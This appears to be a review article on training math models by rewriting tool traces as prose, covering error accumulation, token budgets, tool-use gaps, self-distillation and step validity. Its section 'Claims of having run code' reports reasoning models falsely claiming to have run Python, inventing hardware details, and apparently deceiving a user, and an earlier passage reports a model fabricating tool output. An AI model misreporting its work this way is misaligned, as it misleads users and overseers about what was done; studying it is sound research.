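Tools can help a model find a method, though. Cheng and colleagues had another model label the main purpose of the code in their model's correct solutions. Exploration, such as working out small cases and guessing a pattern, was more common than plain arithmetic. A rewrite can report the pattern, but on a new problem the student has to work out the small cases in words before it can find a pattern.

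### Small error rates over many steps

The chance of finishing a calculation without an error shrinks with each added step, such as each carry in a long addition. If each step is independently correct 99.9% of the time, the chance that 1,000 steps are all correct is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Accuracy per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
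| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

For a 90% chance of getting a million steps right, a model could afford only about one error in ten million steps.

These figures assume that the model never corrects itself. If it corrected nine out of ten errors, a per-step accuracy of 99.9% would become 99.99%, and its chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly would rise from 37% to 90%. But checking uses tokens, and the checks can also be wrong.

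The number of steps in long multiplication grows quickly with the length of the numbers. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes 400 single-digit products and roughly as many additions. A model with 99.9% accuracy on each step would get all 800 steps right about 45% of the time.

Even four-digit multiplication is hard to learn from answers alone. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, a small transformer trained this way got fewer than 1% of the products right. It learned the digits at the ends of the answer but never the ones in the middle, and a larger version did no better. Another small model was first trained with the steps written out, which for 12 × 34 would be 48, 360 and the running sum 408. The researchers removed some of the steps at each stage of training until only the question and answer remained, and this model got 100% right.

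This is encouraging for training on rewrites, because the written steps taught a calculation that the answers alone did not. But the result covers only numbers of one length, and longer ones may be much harder. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) argues that multiplication looks hard mainly because of how models receive and process the numbers. When the multiplication is laid out on a two-dimensional grid, each step involves only neighbouring cells. A network with just 321 parameters learned the rule for these steps from numbers of up to 6 binary digits, then made no mistakes in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 digits.

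Five other networks, including transformers, also learned to predict single steps perfectly on the same grid. When they had to apply the step repeatedly to longer numbers, their accuracy fell to 0%. High accuracy on the steps of short problems may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on long ones, and the table above could overstate how well models do.

### Code with no interpreter

Some models write programs even when nothing can run them. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) found Python in 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 problems, although the model had no interpreter. The model wrote both the program and its output. Asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote code for the distance formula, followed by the output 10.816653826391969, which is correct to 14 decimal places. It then gave the exact answer, 3√13.

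Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 60.9% of its answers right when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. (A table in Shao and colleagues' paper gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) The gap might exist because the model wrote code mostly for easier problems, so Shao and colleagues also made models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Qwen2.5-Math-7B's overall score rose to 64.4%, but Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. Writing code evidently helps only some models. Shao and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Math saw many solutions with code and outputs in its early training.

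If so, the student in the SymPy experiment may have practised predicting a tool's results long before it was trained on the rewrites, since it is a further-trained version of the same model.

Memory may also explain some of the accurate outputs. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026). Shao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with random rewards raised the model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, and its use of code rose to over 90% of answers. One explanation is that the training algorithm strengthens whatever a model already tends to do. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the gains mainly to test problems in the training data, and reports that only correct rewards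 gave stable gains on fresh problems. The explanation is still disputed. Memory can't account for all of the accurate outputs, because the model stayed accurate when researchers changed the numbers in familiar problems.

Predicting the result of a search is much harder than predicting a square root. Cheng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model only on tool traces and then took the tool away. One problem involved writing whole numbers by adding or subtracting a fixed number of powers of 2. The model wrote a program to test whether four powers could make 31, then made up the output "False". A real run would have tried 5,280 combinations and found 16 + 8 + 8 − 1 = 31.

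The model treated its invented result as evidence and based a false general rule on it. It then repeated nearly identical lines of code more than 1,500 times, until it ran out of tokens. Its accuracy without tools on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, had fallen from 54.3% to 34.1%. Adding ordinary text solutions to the training data raised it to 49.0%. These failures are a good reason to rewrite tool calls as worked steps, since a student model that learns to produce an output after each call will do so even if it can't calculate it.

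### A loop over a million cases

This line of Python counts the numbers up to a million that are divisible by 3 or 5:

```
sum(1 for n in range(1, 1000001) if n % 3 == 0 or n % 5 == 0)
```

At ten tokens per number, writing out the same check in prose would take ten million tokens. A mathematician would count the 333,333 multiples of 3 and the 200,000 multiples of 5, then subtract the 66,666 multiples of 15 that appear in both groups:

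$$
333{,}333 + 200{,}000 - 66{,}666 = 466{,}667
$$

Other searches have no known shortcut. For example, nobody has a formula for how many whole numbers *n* up to a million make *n*² + 1 prime. Odd values of *n* above 1 can be skipped because *n*² + 1 is then even and greater than 2, but about 500,000 cases remain. A program can test them all quickly, but a model working in words could not realistically finish.

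### The token-budget argument

Lin and Xu formalize this difference in length. They group solutions by their core algorithm, so a loop and a prose account of the same loop count as one strategy. A strategy is feasible within a budget of *B* tokens if the model has some chance of writing a version that fits, counting the problem, the model's text and anything the tool returns. They prove that every strategy feasible for a model without an interpreter is also feasible for the same model with one, and that the interpreter makes some others feasible.

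In the proof, a model with a tool loses no strategies because it can ignore the tool. It gains one from any algorithm whose prose account grows with the size of the problem while its program stays about the same length. At a large enough size, the program still fits in *B* tokens but the prose does not.

The claim that a tool takes nothing away is about what a model could write, which may differ from what it does write. Cheng and colleagues found that offering Python to the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lowered its score on BeyondAIME from 66.0% to 58.0%, even though the model almost never called it. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports an average drop of about 24% for leading models on AIME problems classed as simple for them.

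The argument also requires the input to be short. Lin and Xu give the example of a linear system with 1,000 equations and 1,000 unknowns, which a program can solve with one command. But the system has a million coefficients, which would use up the budget unless they came from a file or a formula. Running time doesn't count, so a loop over 2¹⁰⁰ cases is feasible by this definition, although no computer could finish it.

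For a student trained on prose, the most important limitation is that the theorem counts strategies and not problems. Their own polygon problem shows why. At 50 tokens per pair, checking 10,000 pairs in words would take 500,000 tokens, about 30 times the 16,384 that Lin and Xu allow. But the equation also has a short solution. Let f(x) be its left side minus π. At the two ends,

$$
f(0) = \frac{(n-6)\pi}{6}, \qquad f(1) = \frac{(m-6)\pi}{6}
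$$

and between them the graph curves upward like a bowl.

- If *m* and *n* are both at most 6, neither end is above zero, so the graph is below zero everywhere between them and the equation has no solution.
- If one number is at most 5 and the other at least 7, the ends have opposite signs, so the graph crosses zero. (It never does so at x = 1/2.)
- If both are at least 7, f(x) is always at least 3.5 − π, because arcsin *t* is never less than *t* here. This is above zero, so again there is no solution.
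- If one is 6 and the other at least 7, the graph slopes down to zero at one end and is above it everywhere else.

Only the second case gives solutions, and it contains 2 × 5 × 94 = 940 pairs. A student that found this argument could write it in a few hundred tokens. It would then have solved the problem without running the loop, which by the theorem would still be infeasible in words.

Some problems must be out of reach without the tool, because a model does only a limited amount of calculation per token. It is hard to prove this of any particular competition problem, because the proof would have to show that every method is too long. A model would not learn the shorter argument from an accurate account of the loop, so whoever writes the training text has to find that argument separately.

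Lin and Xu's experiments show that tools also help in practice. They trained Qwen3-8B to use Python and compared it with a text-only version on 512 of the hardest problems in Omni-MATH, an olympiad collection. With one attempt per problem, the tool model solved 51.3% and the text model 35.9%. When each model had 256 attempts per problem and needed only one to succeed, they solved 82.0% and 68.4%. The tool model alone solved 15.4% of the problems in that setting, and the text model alone solved 1.8%.

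The tool helped most on problems that a standard algorithm can solve. The model with the tool still scored about 9 points higher on the most abstract problems, but some of that gap may come from training. It was trained with reinforcement learning on 10,000 problems, while the text-only model in this comparison appears to be the ordinary Qwen3-8B.

### How large the gap is in 2026

Cheng and colleagues make a cleaner comparison: they trained two Qwen3 models on problems both with and without Python, then tested each model both ways with up to 80,000 tokens per answer. HMMT is a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students, IMOAnswerBench contains olympiad problems with short answers, and APEX is a problem set on which most open models score near zero.

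| Test | 4B, no tool | 4B, tool | Gap | 30B, no tool | 30B, tool | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 79.2 | 96.7 | 17.5 | 89.2 | 99.2 | 10.0 |
| HMMT 2025 | 71.3 | 86.7 | 15.4 | 81.7 | 92.5 | 10.8 |
| BeyondAIME | 58.5 | 71.3 | 12.8 | 71.0 | 82.5 | 11.5 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 61.0 | 68.9 | 7.9 | 72.3 | 80.3 | 8.0 |
| APEX 2025 | 5.6 | 13.9 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

For the larger model, the gap is 8 to 12 points on every test except APEX. The APEX scores are all consistent with 36 attempts in total, so 16.7% would be only six correct answers.

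The gap is probably smaller for stronger models. DeepSeek-V3.2, which is much larger, scored 90.8% on HMMT without tools. Its scores without tools close 84% of the 30-billion-parameter model's gap on HMMT, 50% on BeyondAIME and 34% on IMOAnswerBench.

For the model that Huang and colleagues trained on SymPy rewrites, the gap was already known in 2025. Bai, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with and without Python:

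| Test | No tool | Tool | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.0 | 78.8 | 3.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 45.2 | 59.3 | 14.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 8.1 | 25.8 | 17.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 5.0 | 18.8 | 13.8 |
| OlymMATH | 3.4 | 18.4 | 15.0 |

A tool could therefore add little on MATH500 but a lot on competition problems. Even if the SymPy student's gains of one or two points on AMC and AIME are real, they are only about a tenth of what Python adds. The comparison is rough because the two groups tested the model under different conditions and Python can do more than the 26 SymPy functions.

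All such gaps depend on how well a model uses its tool. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), most models did worse at mathematics with tools than without them, and rewording the prompt changed one Qwen3 model's accuracy with tools by up to 36 points. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) finds that models often call a tool just to confirm answers they have already worked out, so the tool can do little to improve them.

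How much the tool helps also depends on the kind of problem. Bai and colleagues found that code helped least in geometry. Cheng and colleagues found that the problems their model could solve only with Python mostly needed a large search. A bigger text-only model makes fewer mistakes per step, but it still has to write out every case unless it finds a shorter method.

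## Effects of writing the steps with the result already known

A model rewriting a tool trace already has the result, so it can leave out the search that a model working in words needs to find each step. Its solution can still read as if someone had worked it out by hand.

Suppose a solution depends on whether 1,000,009 is prime, and a tool has found that it equals 293 × 3,413. A rewrite might say:

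> Since 1,000,009 = 293 × 3,413, it is not prime.

This factorization is valid, and a single multiplication confirms it. But a person using trial division would try 61 primes before reaching 293, and the sentence shows none of that work.

A student model lowers its training loss by making 293 more likely at this point in the text. It may memorise the factor, but that won't help with the next seven-digit number. It has learned only that a divisor appears at this point in the solution, so for the next number it will probably write one that looks plausible.

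In symbols, the writer produces the text *y* from the problem *x* and the tool's result *r*, with probability q(y | x, r). The student has to produce *y* from *x* alone, so the closest match it can learn is an average:

$$
p(y \mid x) = \sum_r b(r \mid x)\, q(y \mid x, r)
$$

Here b(r | x) is the probability the student gives to each possible result. If the student can calculate the result, b gives the correct one probability 1, and the average reproduces the writer's text. If it can't, the probability is spread over many results, and the student states one of them as firmly as the writer did. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) cites an analysis that describes the same effect in a related training method, where the student learns an average of many teachers without the extra information each of them had.

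How much this matters depends on how much harder a step is to find than to use. In the rewrite of Euclid's algorithm, the writer copied the remainders from a log, but each one follows from the line before by a small division that a student can learn to do. A factor, an unusual substitution or the one case in thousands that works is much harder to find than to use. Ordinary textbooks have some of this problem because human authors also leave out their searches, but a tool extends it to steps that nobody would have found by hand.

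### Who sees the result

The groups that rewrite tool use give their writing models different amounts of information.

| Writer | What it receives | What it does not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Translator (Huang and colleagues) | One call's function name, description and inputs | SymPy's result, the rest of the trace |
| Rephraser (Huang and colleagues) | The plan, comments, calls, results and translations | Nothing withheld from the trace |
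| Writing model (Jung and colleagues) | The question, the input and every logged value | Nothing withheld from the log |
| First pass (Zhou and colleagues) | The picture, the question, earlier notes, the latest call and its result | The correct answer |
| Second pass (Zhou and colleagues) | The picture, the question, all the notes, the correct answer | The raw tool trace |

Only the Translator has to find its own steps. To factor 1,000,009, for example, it would have to find the factor 293 without help to pass the Judge's check. The known result still affects which steps are kept, because the Translator can try several times and the Judge keeps an attempt that matches SymPy. A lucky guess is therefore kept, and the failed attempts are discarded.

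The Rephraser already has every result when it writes. Huang and colleagues prompt it to write one flowing solution in which each step builds on the last, which favours text without wrong turns. That did no harm in the circle problem, since the Solver had set out the two possible distances before it called SymPy. The risk is greater where a translation has failed and the original call stays in the trace, because any steps the Rephraser supplies there must lead to a result it already has.

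Jung and colleagues go further, since their model must write as if it had never seen the trace. In their puzzle about 17 people in a circle, a writer given the answer, that number 11 survives, can omit any reasoning that leads to 13, so the reader never learns that this reasoning was tempting.

Zhou and colleagues withhold the correct answer in the first pass to prevent the model from making up evidence to fit it. Each statement about the picture has to come from the tool's result, from something the student had already observed, or from an earlier note. The second pass can use the answer to organise the explanation but must not add objects, values or relations that are missing from the notes. These rules help keep the text faithful to the evidence, but they don't help with a step like the factor 293. The writer still sees the tool's output in the first pass, so the student has to learn to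 produce a distance that the writer read off.

None of these groups trained two students on solutions that differed only in whether the writer could see the result. Zhou and colleagues' two-pass text worked better than their one-pass text, but splitting the work changed more than who saw the answer. Jung and colleagues' comparison comes closer, since both writers had the method and only one had the recorded values. With Qwen3-8B as the student, the text written from recorded values led to 88.8% on MATH500 and 63.1% on LiveBench mathematics, against 87.6% and 62.2% for the other text. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, as already reported, the order was reversed. So there is no sign that seeing the values hurt, but this is a mild case because the student had the program in its prompt during training and could in principle recompute most of the steps.

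### A teacher that has read the solution

On-policy self-distillation, a training method from 2026, tests the same problem more directly. The student model writes its own attempt at a problem. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, receives the problem together with privileged information, usually a worked solution. At each position in the student's attempt, the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The teacher never writes a solution for the student to copy.

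Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, give the objective as an average divergence between the two sets of probabilities. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, it is

$$
L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{v} p_T(v \mid x, c, y_{<i}) \log \frac{p_T(v \mid x, c, y_{<i})}{p_S(v \mid x, y_{<i})}\right]
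$$

The student's attempt *y* has *N* tokens, and *y*₍<ᵢ₎ is the part before position *i*. The inner sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. The student and teacher both see the problem *x*, but only the teacher sees the privileged information *c*.

Suppose the student has written "1,000,009 =" and 293 is a single token. The student gives 293 a probability of 0.01, and the teacher, with the solution in its prompt, gives it 0.95. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) shows that the loss pushes each token's score up or down in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's, which here is 0.94. This pushes the student strongly towards the right factor without any division that leads to it. Many of the experiments cap how much any one vocabulary item can add to the loss, which limits pushes like this.

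### Good solvers, poor teachers

Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how much the privileged information helped the teacher and how much it helped the student in *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*. They gave 725 competition problems to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, with eight attempts at each, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. They then used the same model as both teacher and student, and tested the trained students on AIME 2025 with no extra information.

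| Teacher's extra information | Problems the teacher solves | Student on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None (student untrained) | 76.4% | 66% |
| Full solution | 95.9% | 56% |
| Plan of the solution | 99.4% | 56% |
| List of subproblems | 99.2% | 63% |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the students' losses amount to about three problems, three problems and one problem. Robert and Qader warn that scores on such tests can differ by up to 15 points between two runs of the same model. In Du and colleagues' main experiment, the student trained with full solutions matched the untrained model on AIME 2025 and on the average of four competitions. The evidence that the teacher's access to the solution made students worse is therefore weak. However, the student gained nothing even though having the solution raised its teacher's score by about 20 points.

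Some students also picked up the teacher's wording, referring to "the given solution" in their AIME solutions although they had received only the question. To find the source of this wording, Du and colleagues ran a separate test that gave the teacher a private chart of the solution's steps. They found places where the teacher strongly disagreed with the student's next token, kept that token, and let the teacher continue the text. Within 16 tokens, 507 of the continuations mentioned the private chart, and 64 contained a sign of correcting an error, such as "Wait—not necessarily." Training on the teacher's output at these points would therefore mostly teach the student to refer to a document it doesn't have.

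Only 1.15% of tokens had a gap this large between the teacher's and the student's log-probabilities, but those tokens made up 34% of the total gap.

Qiu and Agarwal tested a case closer to rewriting, in which the model has the solution. They picked problems that a Qwen3 model had failed in all 12 attempts, then had the same model retry them with different extra text. The 8-billion-parameter model solved none with the problem alone, 1.4% with a solution to another problem, and 58.6% with the right solution. Across the three model sizes, a third of the confirmed improvements on these hard problems closely copied the supplied solution, and fewer than half contained a complete derivation of their own. On an easier set, 10% were close copies and 87.5% were self-contained.

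Having the solution also didn't make the model good at spotting mistakes. When its prompt contained a student's unfinished solution with an error in it, the model reached a valid answer in 74.5% to 88.5% of attempts, depending on its size. In a separate test, when asked whether such a solution was correct so far, it flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the flawed ones. It could evidently reach a valid answer by following the solution it had, without identifying the student's error.

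### How much the solution itself contributes

A student can improve under this method without learning anything from the worked solution. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they write a long block of reasoning before writing a solution. Researchers often turn this mode on for the teacher and off for the student, which gives the teacher an advantage unrelated to the worked solution.

To separate the two, Qiu and Agarwal withheld the solution from the teacher but left its thinking mode on. When they tested the students without thinking mode, those whose teacher had not seen the solution scored higher on average at all three model sizes, by 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points. The 1.4-point difference could be due to chance. When teacher and student used the same mode throughout, the standard method with solutions gave no lasting gain.

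Three other groups varied what the teacher saw. Li and colleagues kept teacher and student in the same mode and averaged over five models. Tian, Liu and colleagues (*What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, 2026) gave some teachers short hints, such as the general category of the problem. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (*What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, 2026) compared teachers shown the solution in several forms with teachers shown no extra information. The table shows how many points the student's accuracy changed from before training.

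| Teacher's extra information | Li and colleagues, five models | Tian and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Zhang, Chow and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solution | +0.9 | +4.5 | +3.1 |
| Correct answer only | −3.7 | +4.6 | +2.4 |
| Solution to another problem | −0.7 | | |
| Another problem's answer | | | +1.7 |
| Category of the problem | | +5.1 | |
| None | | | +1.8 |

In the experiment by Li and colleagues, students trained with either the correct answer or an unrelated worked solution scored below the untrained model on average. Those trained with the unrelated solution scored 3 points higher than those trained with the correct answer, and about 4 points higher when the students wrote longer attempts. Li and colleagues also tried replacing the correct answers with wrong ones. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 34.0% to 39.9% with correct answers and to 42.2% with one set of wrong ones, while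 OLMo-3-7B-Think fell from 63.5% to 57.4% and 58.9%, respectively. The teacher's signal seems to depend at least as much on the form of its whole prompt as on whether the prompt contains the correct answer.

Tian and colleagues found no such penalty for the bare answer. It came within 0.2 points of the full solution for their two larger models but trailed by 1.8 points for the smallest. The difference may come from thinking mode, which was on for the teacher and off for the student's attempts. If most of the gain came from that mismatch, the choice of extra information would matter less. They also used each student's best score on each test during training, which raises all their figures somewhat. Their best hints beat the full solution by 1.4 and 1.6 points for the two larger models. A category hint averaged 18 tokens, against 657 for a solution, so it could hardly have conveyed the steps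 to the student.

Worked solutions may sometimes help. In the experiment by Zhang, Chow and colleagues, a student whose teacher was given a polished solution gained 1.3 points more than one whose teacher had no extra information, although the difference was not statistically significant after they corrected for testing six versions. In another model, SmolLM3-3B, a complete reasoning trace added 2 points midway through training. By the end, that student had fallen below its starting score, but by less than the student whose teacher had no extra information.

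### From scoring attempts to writing them

These results apply only partly to fine-tuning on rewrites. In self-distillation, the teacher can only react to the student's own attempt, so if the attempt goes wrong early, the teacher can't present the right steps in order. A rewrite presents them in order, each following from correct earlier text. This may be why the image student learned a good deal from prose that it hadn't learned from answers alone. So the finding that solutions add little to self-distillation doesn't prove that rewrites add little.

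However, fine-tuning on a rewrite exposes the student more directly to the effects of hindsight. The writer, which already knows the result, produces the entire text, and the student is trained on every unsupported step in it, whereas in self-distillation the student writes the text itself and learns from the teacher's preferences for each token. Du and colleagues also fine-tuned their model in the ordinary way on the same 725 problems. Its average over four competitions rose from 65.9% to 66.7%, or about one more problem out of 120, which is too small a difference to show whether ordinary fine-tuning avoids the trouble.

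Qiu and Agarwal found that models copy more from the solution on hard problems. This is probably the most relevant result, because a tool also helps most on hard problems. A rewriting model given SymPy's answer may write a proper derivation for an easy quadratic but only restate the result for a difficult system of equations.

Leaked phrases such as "the given solution" are easy to remove from rewrites with a word search, but a factor that appears without a derivation has no telltale wording. A measure that Du and colleagues use might help to find such steps. They calculate how likely the student, which lacks the private information, would be to write the teacher's next few words. When the typical probability of these words was below about 2% per token, 91% of the continuations relied on the private information. Anyone preparing rewrites could score each step this way and send the least likely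 ones back for a derivation. Some good ideas would also get low probabilities, so it would be a mistake to delete those steps automatically.

Du and colleagues had more success with a revised method that shows the teacher only the steps the student has already reached and the ones that come next. It raised the student's average on three competitions from 62.2% to 68.9%, about six more problems out of 90, although this version also seems to have reordered the training problems by difficulty. A rewriting model could be restricted in a similar way, seeing each of the tool's results only after it had written the reasoning that led to that call.

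### Claims of having run code

A model can also describe tool use that never happened. *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model*, published by the research lab Transluce in April 2025, tested an early version of an OpenAI reasoning model without a code tool. The model still frequently claimed to have run Python. In one conversation about how it had timed a program, it wrote that it had taken the measurements outside ChatGPT and copied in the numbers. It specified a 2021 MacBook Pro with 32 GB of memory and the version of Python. Transluce found similar behaviour in OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini.

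Transluce offered several possible explanations. Language models invent details, tend to go along with what a user seems to expect, and can learn to exploit flaws in how training rewards them. Other explanations apply more to reasoning models. A model trained with tools may act as if it still had them when it has to work without them. Training that rewards only correct final answers doesn't reward a model for admitting that it couldn't do a calculation. And if the system discards the model's private reasoning after each reply, a model that has to explain an earlier number has no record of how it produced that number.

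Halstead and Westover describe a related case in which a user asks o3-mini to carry out an algorithm exactly as written because the answer matters. They argue that the model's private reasoning shows it deceiving the user on purpose, and suggest that training models to reason about OpenAI's policies, as OpenAI does, could cause this. They also list other hypotheses and ways to test them. A broader tendency to make more claims may contribute. OpenAI reported that o3 made more claims than o1 when answering questions about people, which led to more correct claims and more false ones.

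In 2026, the small model that Cheng and colleagues had trained only on tool traces made up a program's output after Python was removed, which fits the explanation about missing tools. None of the groups that train models on rewrites reports how often those models write that they have run something.

A rewrite that leaves a tool result unexplained has a different fault. "Solving this system gives x = 1, y = 2 and z = 3" omits the working, but it is a statement about the equations, not a claim that anyone ran a program. "I ran this in Python and got 940" describes what the writer did, so it is false if the writer had no Python, even if 940 is correct.

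In the polygon problem, a program checked 10,000 pairs and found 940. A rewriting model told not to mention code could turn this into "Checking all 10,000 pairs gives 940." That is true of the program, but a student model that learns to write such sentences will claim to have made checks that it never made. Searching the rewrites for words such as "Python" or "SymPy" would not catch these sentences.

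## Whether the trained model's written steps are valid

Even if every rewrite were free of errors, a student model could still write false steps, because it must write its own solution to each new problem. Huang and colleagues scored their SymPy student only on its final answers, so nobody knows how many of its correct answers came from solutions with false steps.

Testing whether the model's written steps are valid requires problems whose steps a program can check. Puduppully and colleagues use artificial word problems from iGSM, a generator that Ye, Xu and colleagues introduced in *Physics of Language Models* (2024).

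### Problems that a program can check step by step

One iGSM problem gives these facts:

- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the small intestine).
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.

The question is how many organs each salt marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so every quantity is between 0 and 22. The generator also supplies a solution, which gives each quantity a letter:

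$$
\begin{aligned}
w &= 18 && \text{(ilea per manatee)} \\
A &= 3 + w = 21 && \text{(manatees per marsh)} \\
Q &= A = 21 && \text{(salivary glands per manatee)} \\
m &= Q + w = 39 \to 16 && \text{(organs per manatee)} \\
z &= A \times m = 336 \to 14 && \text{(organs per marsh)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The walruses are irrelevant. The problem never mentions the last two quantities before the question, so the solver must infer that a manatee's organs are its glands plus its ilea. This solution takes five operations, one per line.

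The generator lists the quantities each step needs, and the checker compares a model's solution with that list. It tests whether the model defined each letter before using it, used the right inputs, did the arithmetic correctly and finished with the quantity in the question. For example, 21 × 16 = 15 would fail the arithmetic test. The equation m = A + w would fail the input test, even though A and Q are both 21, because a manatee's organs do not include the marsh's manatees.

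The checker doesn't test how a step combines its inputs, so it can pass invalid steps. In one solution that passed, the model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard, and the number of lizards by the number of bones in a crocodile, and answered 22 instead of 20. A similar mix-up could leave the answer unchanged, so the checker may also miss some invalid solutions with correct answers.

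### Valid training steps, invalid written steps

Puduppully and colleagues trained a network with 124 million parameters from scratch on about 51 million problems. Every training solution was valid, and none needed more than 15 operations. They tested the network on 4,096 problems at each of several difficulty levels, including levels harder than any in the training data.

| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with invalid steps | Invalid solutions that fail only when compared with the problem |
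|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 19 of 20 |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 200 of 256 |
| 21 | 77.8% | 12.5% | 251 of 397 |
| 22 | 67.8% | 21.4% | 328 of 595 |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 384 of 750 |

Almost all correct answers to problems with 15 operations have valid steps, but at 23 operations nearly a third of correct answers include invalid steps. About half of those invalid solutions look fine on their own because they define every letter and get every sum right, but they use the wrong quantity in some step. The checker recorded no arithmetic errors in any invalid solution with a correct answer, so redoing the sums would not have exposed these mistakes.

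A wrong step can lead to a right answer in several ways. At 23 operations, 377 of the invalid solutions used wrong inputs. In 234 of them, the wrong input or the step's result happened to have the correct value. In 119, a later multiplication by zero removed the error. For example, the model multiplied the number of mitral valves in a cheetah, which was zero, by the number of cells in the wrong organ. In another 20, the wrong value affected later steps but the answer was still right. One of these problems subtracts a quantity from the same quantity plus 5, which gives 5 whatever the quantity is. In the last four, the model never used the wrong value again.

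Such accidents are probably more common in iGSM than in ordinary mathematics, because there are only 23 possible values and about 15% of the answers are 0. If the 234 solutions with matching values counted as valid, the share of invalid solutions at 23 operations would fall from 31.6% to 21.7%.

The network may also be weaker than it could be. It gave both a correct answer and valid steps on 39.7% of the problems with 23 operations, while Ye and colleagues reported 76.8% for theirs. So at most 23.2% of their network's correct answers could have had invalid steps. Doubling the length of training only lowered the invalid share from 31.6% to about 29%, so longer training doesn't explain the difference. Even with these allowances, the steps probably become much less reliable beyond the training range.

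### Swapped and shuffled steps

Puduppully and colleagues also trained networks on corrupted steps, always followed by the correct answer. One network was trained on steps from other problems, and others on solutions in which the tokens of the first 10%, 30% or more of the sentences were in random order. A final network was trained to give the answer with no steps.

| Training text | Average, up to 15 operations | 10 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
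|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid steps | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 95.4% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5% | 90.7% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| Steps from other problems | 81.7% | 36.6% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No steps | 87.6% | 58.2% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

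The network trained on other problems' steps never wrote a valid solution, yet it answered 82% of the familiar problems correctly. The network with no steps got 88%, so the 82% is not evidence that meaningless steps help. Nearly half of the familiar test problems need four operations or fewer, and both networks could evidently solve those without useful written steps. On problems that need 20 operations or more, both score close to the 15% that a model would get by always answering 0.

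Training on shuffled text still helped. At 15 operations, the network trained with 30% of the sentences shuffled scored 75%, against 25% for the network trained without steps. Shuffling 10% barely lowered the score, although in practice it scrambled 21% of the tokens because the researchers always shuffled whole sentences.

None of the shuffled networks' solutions passes the checker, since each one opens with a jumble. But the jumble still contains useful numbers. In one solution, the readable part starts by using 13 and 22, the correct values of two quantities that the opening should have worked out. In another, the model takes a 5 from the jumble where it needs 19, and so gets the wrong answer. These solutions are invalid because part of each is unreadable, but they are still related to the problem.

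So steps can be useful without being valid, but in these experiments they were useful only when they concerned the right problem.

A solution with no unnecessary steps can also give a misleading impression. Ye and colleagues found that their models calculated only the quantities a question required, and took this as a sign of planning, but the training solutions did the same. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a network on solutions that worked out every quantity, the share of its solutions with no unnecessary steps fell from 99.9% to 40.2% on 15-operation problems. They also gave the original network familiar problems with a different final question. On 20-operation problems, the share of its correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and most of the extra steps led towards the original question. Likewise, a student trained on the Rephraser's tidy prose may write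 tidy solutions simply because it has learned the style.

### Mazes and reading questions

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on mazes. Their networks, with about 380 million parameters, learned to write out a run of A\*, a standard algorithm for finding short paths, and then give the path. Each line of the run records a cell, its distance from the start and its estimated distance to the goal. A program can replay the run and find any illegal move.

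The networks' steps became less reliable on harder problems, as in iGSM. In one test, 87.9% of the correct paths came with valid runs when the searches were as long as those in training, but only 51.8% did for the longest searches. Accuracy fell from 67.8% to 16.2%.

A network trained on runs swapped in from other mazes found 83.3% of the paths in familiar mazes, compared with 79.9% for one trained on correct runs and 10.0% for one trained without runs. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a consistent pattern matters more than a meaningful one. But the swapped steps in iGSM were also consistent, and training on them gave worse results than training on no steps.

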